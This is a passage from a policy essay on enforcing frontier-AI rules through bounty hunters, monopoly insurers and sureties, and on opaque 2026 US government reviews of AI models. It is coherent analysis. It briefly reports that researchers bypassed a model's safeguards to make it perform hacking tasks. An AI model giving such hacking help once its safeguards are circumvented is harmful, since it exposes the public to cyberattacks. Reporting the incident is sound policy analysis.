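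He is more worried about people who raise the amounts for their own benefit. He calls the ability to make others owe you more, just because you want the money, "a huge and dangerous power". Wealthy insurers and full enforcement would make it more dangerous, because insurers would pay every inflated fine. He thinks existing legal systems may handle the problem well enough for his scheme to work, but he offers no way to test whether they do.

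### When profit meets a bad law

The same reader argued that profit multiplies a legal system's existing injustices, and pointed to America's private prisons. Suppose 1,000 researchers a year break a badly written rule, and 900 of them do no harm. A small team of inspectors might prosecute only the 20 who worry them most. Bounty hunters paid the same amount for every conviction might prosecute 500 at random, about 450 of whom would be harmless.

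Hanson answers that people should fix bad laws directly, and he compares weakening enforcement to making police officers wear bricks on their ankles. That is a fair reply if the legislature made a mistake and will correct it, but it is weaker when legislators deliberately wrote a broad rule because they expected officials to apply it sensibly. A legislature that introduced bounties would have to write the exceptions into such rules.

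Extinction Bounties proposes keeping bounties out of everyday law, which would avoid much of this problem. But leniency can matter even for research that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the law bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and a company exceeds the limit by 1 percent because an engineer misconfigured a job. An inspector could accept a prompt report and a promise to fix the software. A hunter who stood to collect a $10 million bounty would have no reason to be lenient, and officials could not stop the hunter unless the statute let them. Texas deliberately barred its own officials from enforcing SB 8, its abortion law. A legislature could let officials dismiss trivial cases, but those officials might also dismiss serious ones as a favour.

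### Hunters who combine

Hanson's plan also assumes that hunters keep competing. He asks for "especially solid anti-trust regulations" so that hunters cannot conspire to create a police state. For example, they might agree never to investigate one another, or they might divide up industries and sell protection to the companies in them.

A well-connected laboratory is most likely to escape enforcement when cases are expensive to bring. Proving that a laboratory carried out a banned training run could take AI specialists, lawyers and several million dollars, so perhaps only three firms would do it. If each firm independently had an 80 percent chance of being persuaded not to sue, the laboratory would escape 51 percent of the time (0.8³). If the firms coordinated, it would again have to persuade only one organisation.

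The antitrust rules also need an enforcer. If hunters enforce them, a cartel that includes every capable hunter has little to fear unless a member betrays the rest for the bounty. If public officials do, they regain some of the discretion the scheme was supposed to remove, including the choice of which hunting firms to investigate. That is less power than choosing which crimes to prosecute, and most countries already trust officials with it in other markets.

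### One insurer with the power to refuse

Trout wants a single specialised insurer for frontier AI partly because it would "concentrate private regulatory power". He sees this as an advantage because he expects a monopoly insurer to do more to prevent accidents.

A monopoly also means that a developer can't go to another insurer. Suppose the insurer refuses to cover a model unless the company delays it for six months, and the company has good evidence that the delay would make nobody safer. If insurance is mandatory, that refusal amounts to a ban. When an American agency refuses a permit, it generally has to give reasons, and the applicant can ask a court to review them. An insurer deciding whether to sell a large commercial policy usually doesn't owe the applicant a hearing, published reasons or an appeal.

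A mutual creates a further problem because its members compete with one another. Four developers could vote for a rule that only the fifth would find expensive, or refuse to admit a newcomer. A pool of insurers wouldn't have that motive. Insurance regulators must also approve such a pool before it forms, so they could require it to explain refusals and hear complaints.

CSIS objects more broadly that insurers aren't democratically accountable and don't have to consider anything beyond their own losses. American state regulators check that insurers can pay claims and that they treat customers properly, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover. Regulators do have some authority over policy wording, and they used it to approve most of the AI exclusions insurers requested.

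CSIS argues that laws often arrive too late. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s, but the main federal rules that followed covered only particular sectors, such as health care and finance. Meanwhile, insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. Insurers can therefore act faster than Congress, but cyber insurance's weak record of preventing attacks suggests that speed isn't enough.

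Fire safety has a better division of labour, in which insurers contributed what they knew about fires and elected bodies decided what builders must do. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. According to CSIS, these codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Officials could likewise decide whether to give an AI insurer's safety conditions legal force, though a monopoly insurer could enforce its conditions long before any legislature voted on them.

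Insurers may also use their position to change the law. A monopoly insurer would save money if legislators narrowed its clients' liability, and would have plenty to spend on lobbying for this. Trout replies that plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But the industries affected by those reforms had many insurers, and a single insurer backed by the few largest AI developers could organise a campaign much more easily.

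### W&T Offshore and its sureties

A dispute in Texas shows how much power private guarantors can have over a company that needs their backing. The oil company W&T Offshore had $463.3 million of surety bonds at the end of 2024, many of them to guarantee that it would plug wells and remove platforms, and paid $7.5 million for them that year. The company says in its annual report that several sureties then demanded collateral of about $254.7 million, or about 34 times that annual cost.

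The demands varied widely. U.S. Specialty Insurance had issued about $111 million in bonds and asked for $23 million in cash. U.S. Fire wanted collateral for the $93.5 million it said it had guaranteed. Two sureties owned by the insurance group Sompo asked for about $55 million, the full amount of their original bonds, even though the federal offshore regulator had cancelled a $13.1 million bond because W&T had finished the work.

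W&T sued in August 2024, saying that it had paid its premiums and that its finances had not materially worsened. It later accused the sureties of conspiring against it in breach of antitrust law and, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain, asked the court to declare that they had colluded. W&T also said it could not satisfy all the sureties, because giving collateral to one would conflict with the demands of others and might lead them to ask for more. Brewer (2025), in *Oil & Gas Co.'s Antitrust Suit Baseless, Insurers Say*, reported that the sureties said the dispute was only about contracts and asked the court to dismiss the antitrust claims.

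Similar demands don't prove collusion. Several large offshore companies had gone bankrupt and federal rules were changing, so the sureties might all have become nervous at the same time. gCaptain reports that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning in June 2023, which gave the sureties reason to worry that they would have to pay for the work.

The court has so far mostly sided with W&T. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that two of the sureties were not entitled to about $105 million in collateral, according to Law360's *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al*. The judge approved a magistrate's report that had called the sureties' allegations "speculation". The sureties appealed. Executives said in W&T Offshore's *WTI Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that W&T had also almost entirely defeated the sureties' attempt to dismiss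 its claims. Neither ruling settles whether the sureties colluded.

W&T could therefore challenge private power in court, but the ruling on collateral came 19 months after it first sued. An AI developer that lost compulsory cover would have to stop work while it waited for a ruling. W&T also had signed contracts that it could ask a judge to interpret, but a developer whose application for a policy was rejected would have no contract to rely on.

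Tracy Krohn, W&T's chief executive, complained to Reuters of being "at the mercy of" both the federal agency and the surety providers. The agency decides how much security a company needs, and the sureties decide what the company must give them in return for providing it. Delegating part of the job to sureties meant that W&T had to satisfy both, and either could put it out of business.

### When governments act through insurers

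Governments can also use private discretion for their own ends. In 2012 the United States and its European allies wanted to cut Iran's oil exports without stopping tankers by force. They used sanctions to deny tankers carrying Iranian oil protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions and injuries. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could no longer unload at most of their usual destinations, and shipowners stopped taking the cargo. CSIS reports that Iran's exports and oil revenue plummeted.

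Governments chose the target, and the insurers enforced the decision. The governments needed to control only one service that almost every shipowner had to buy. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers themselves decided to withdraw war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. The loss of cover, which no government had ordered, kept most ships away, although the missiles and mines would have discouraged many owners anyway.

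An insurance mandate for AI would give officials a similar way to apply pressure. If one insurer covered every frontier developer, an official who wanted to stop a particular company could press the insurer to refuse coverage instead of issuing an order. The insurer might comply to protect its monopoly, and give ordinary commercial reasons for the refusal. The developer would then have no official decision to challenge in court. A legislature could require officials to put any such request in writing and send the developer a copy, though informal pressure is hard to prove.

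The Iranian case also shows how a country could reach activities abroad. The approach worked because the tankers had to visit ports that required insurance. A foreign AI laboratory faces no similar requirement, unless the cloud companies and chip suppliers it depends on start asking for proof of insurance.

### Whether private governance weakens the state

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argued in July 2025 that handing oversight to private bodies would leave the state less able to govern AI. His article in The Dispatch, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, responded to the early version of California's SB 813, which still included a liability shield.

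Leicht thinks officials would have less reason to follow the technology or stay in touch with experts if private bodies did the work. Lawmakers would grow complacent, and the state would become even less capable, which would seem to justify more outsourcing. He also points out that the shield attracts developers only while ordinary liability law remains unpredictable and frightening, so its supporters would have a reason to oppose reforms that made the law clearer. This second argument no longer applies to SB 813, but it would apply to Ball's version.

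Leicht's other objection is that neither a private regulator nor victims can step in while a company is doing something reckless, though the regulator can withdraw its approval and victims can sue. Financial penalties may not deter developers who believe that their next model will transform the world and make them enormously rich. Only the state can use force to stop them. He would accept private governance only if the government expanded its own capacity at the same time.

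Trout calls crowding out "a very warranted concern" but thinks private and public regulation can strengthen each other. Companies regulate themselves more seriously when they expect the government to act if they don't. Insurers can also test a safety measure and then ask the government to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. Trout admits the subject needs its own paper.

But his first example partly supports Leicht, because the threat of government action works only if officials know enough to carry it out. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had lost its engineers, warnings from the nuclear industry's private institute would have meant much less. The two writers therefore disagree mainly about whether a state that relies on private experts will keep paying for its own. An insurance mandate could help by funding a public team of experts from a small charge on every premium.

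The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that private governance can be quicker and more accountable than experiments run by states if it operates in competitive markets. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under flexible supervision. Competition can make a company accountable to its customers, but much less so to others its product might harm.

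Even Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, accepts part of Leicht's case. Its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* says that private experts can supply technical knowledge, but that deciding which risks to accept is a question of values. It concludes that only government can fill the "democratic deficit", because companies regulating themselves would make that choice for everyone else.

### Public discretion in 2026

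In 2026 the US government reviewed frontier AI models in a much less orderly way than an agency that publishes its rules and hears appeals, which is what critics of private power often compare it with.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security explains that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

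Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

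The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same. A White House official said the government had acted only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to terms that included coordinating with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

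OpenAI soon agreed to a restriction without being ordered to. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI and others had learned from the export controls on Anthropic what the consequences of refusing might be. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

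The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, policy researcher Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines a president approving a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. He wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to overrule a restriction.

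De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but distinguishes a real governance process from one that merely reserves discretion for officials. A real process has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them. This is a useful test for any enforcement system, public or private. The 2026 review fails most of it, and so would a monopoly insurer that refused cover without explanation.

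OpenAI was also in a similar position to a developer refused insurance, because it had agreed to limit its release and so had no formal order to challenge in court. The main difference between officials and insurers is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or hold hearings, but neither can directly dismiss an insurer's executives. Officials can also act much faster. If Fable 5 had posed an immediate danger, being able to shut it down within hours would have been valuable, and no lawsuit, premium or bounty could have stopped it that quickly.

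### Safeguards and their costs

#### Published reasons

Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments. A developer could then see why an insurer had refused to cover it, and outsiders could check whether the insurer treated similar companies alike. But hackers might use a detailed assessment to get around a model's defences. De Mooy points to a compromise in American export controls. For decades the government published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods secret. An insurer could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards and show the full tests only to the developer and a regulator.

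#### More than one insurer

Competition protects developers from an unreasonable refusal, but it also gives reckless developers more chances to find a lenient insurer. Suppose each insurer mistakenly rejects 20 percent of safe developers and mistakenly accepts 20 percent of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, adding insurers has opposite effects on the two groups:

| Number of insurers | Safe developers that find no cover | Dangerous developers that find cover |
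|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 36% |
| Three | 0.8% | 49% |

Three insurers might be better for ordinary business software, but a single insurer with a good appeals process looks safer if one dangerous developer could cause a catastrophe.

A public insurer could also cover companies that private ones refuse. Hanson mentions public insurance open to all to help poor people afford his scheme. A public insurer for AI would need the power to refuse applicants, or it would guarantee cover to the most reckless developers. It would at least have to give applicants the reasons and hearings that public bodies normally provide, but politicians might press it to approve a favoured company or charge too little.

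#### A right of appeal

A mandate could require the insurer to decide within, say, 30 days and let the developer appeal to a panel of specialists. The panel could easily check whether the insurer had followed its own published criteria. Deciding whether the criteria were right would be harder and would require the technical knowledge that governments lack.

If the panel ordered the insurer to provide cover, the insurer would have to risk its money on a company it considered dangerous. It might respond with an enormous premium, which would lead to another appeal. The state could take on the risk in those cases, but taxpayers would then be backing the projects the insurer had rejected. Since a dangerous training run could finish before the panel met, the law would also need to keep the work suspended during an appeal, which makes a short deadline important.

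#### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is a suitable check on hunters and sureties because they are supposed to compete. W&T's lawsuit shows that a company can invoke it without waiting for officials to act. It offers less protection against Trout's insurer, because the mandate would deliberately create a monopoly. Legislators would have to regulate that insurer more like an electricity company, with public oversight of its prices and a duty to serve any developer that met its published conditions.

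#### Amounts fixed by statute

A legislature can set the most important numbers in law instead of leaving them to judges and officials. If the fine is fixed at $1 million a day, a judge decides only whether the violation happened and how long it lasted. Hunters and insurers can also predict a fixed fine, which makes cases easier to finance and policies easier to price.

When amounts are fixed, a laboratory that misread a form owes as much as one that hid a dangerous experiment, unless the statute defines separate offences. Fixed amounts also go out of date, as New Mexico's well bonds did when the state left the minimum unchanged for 40 years. Legislators could tie the amounts to inflation, but the cost of training a dangerous model may change much faster than prices in general. An agency could instead update the amounts every year within statutory limits. Its officials would regain some discretion,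 but they would have to use it in public and apply the same figures to everyone.
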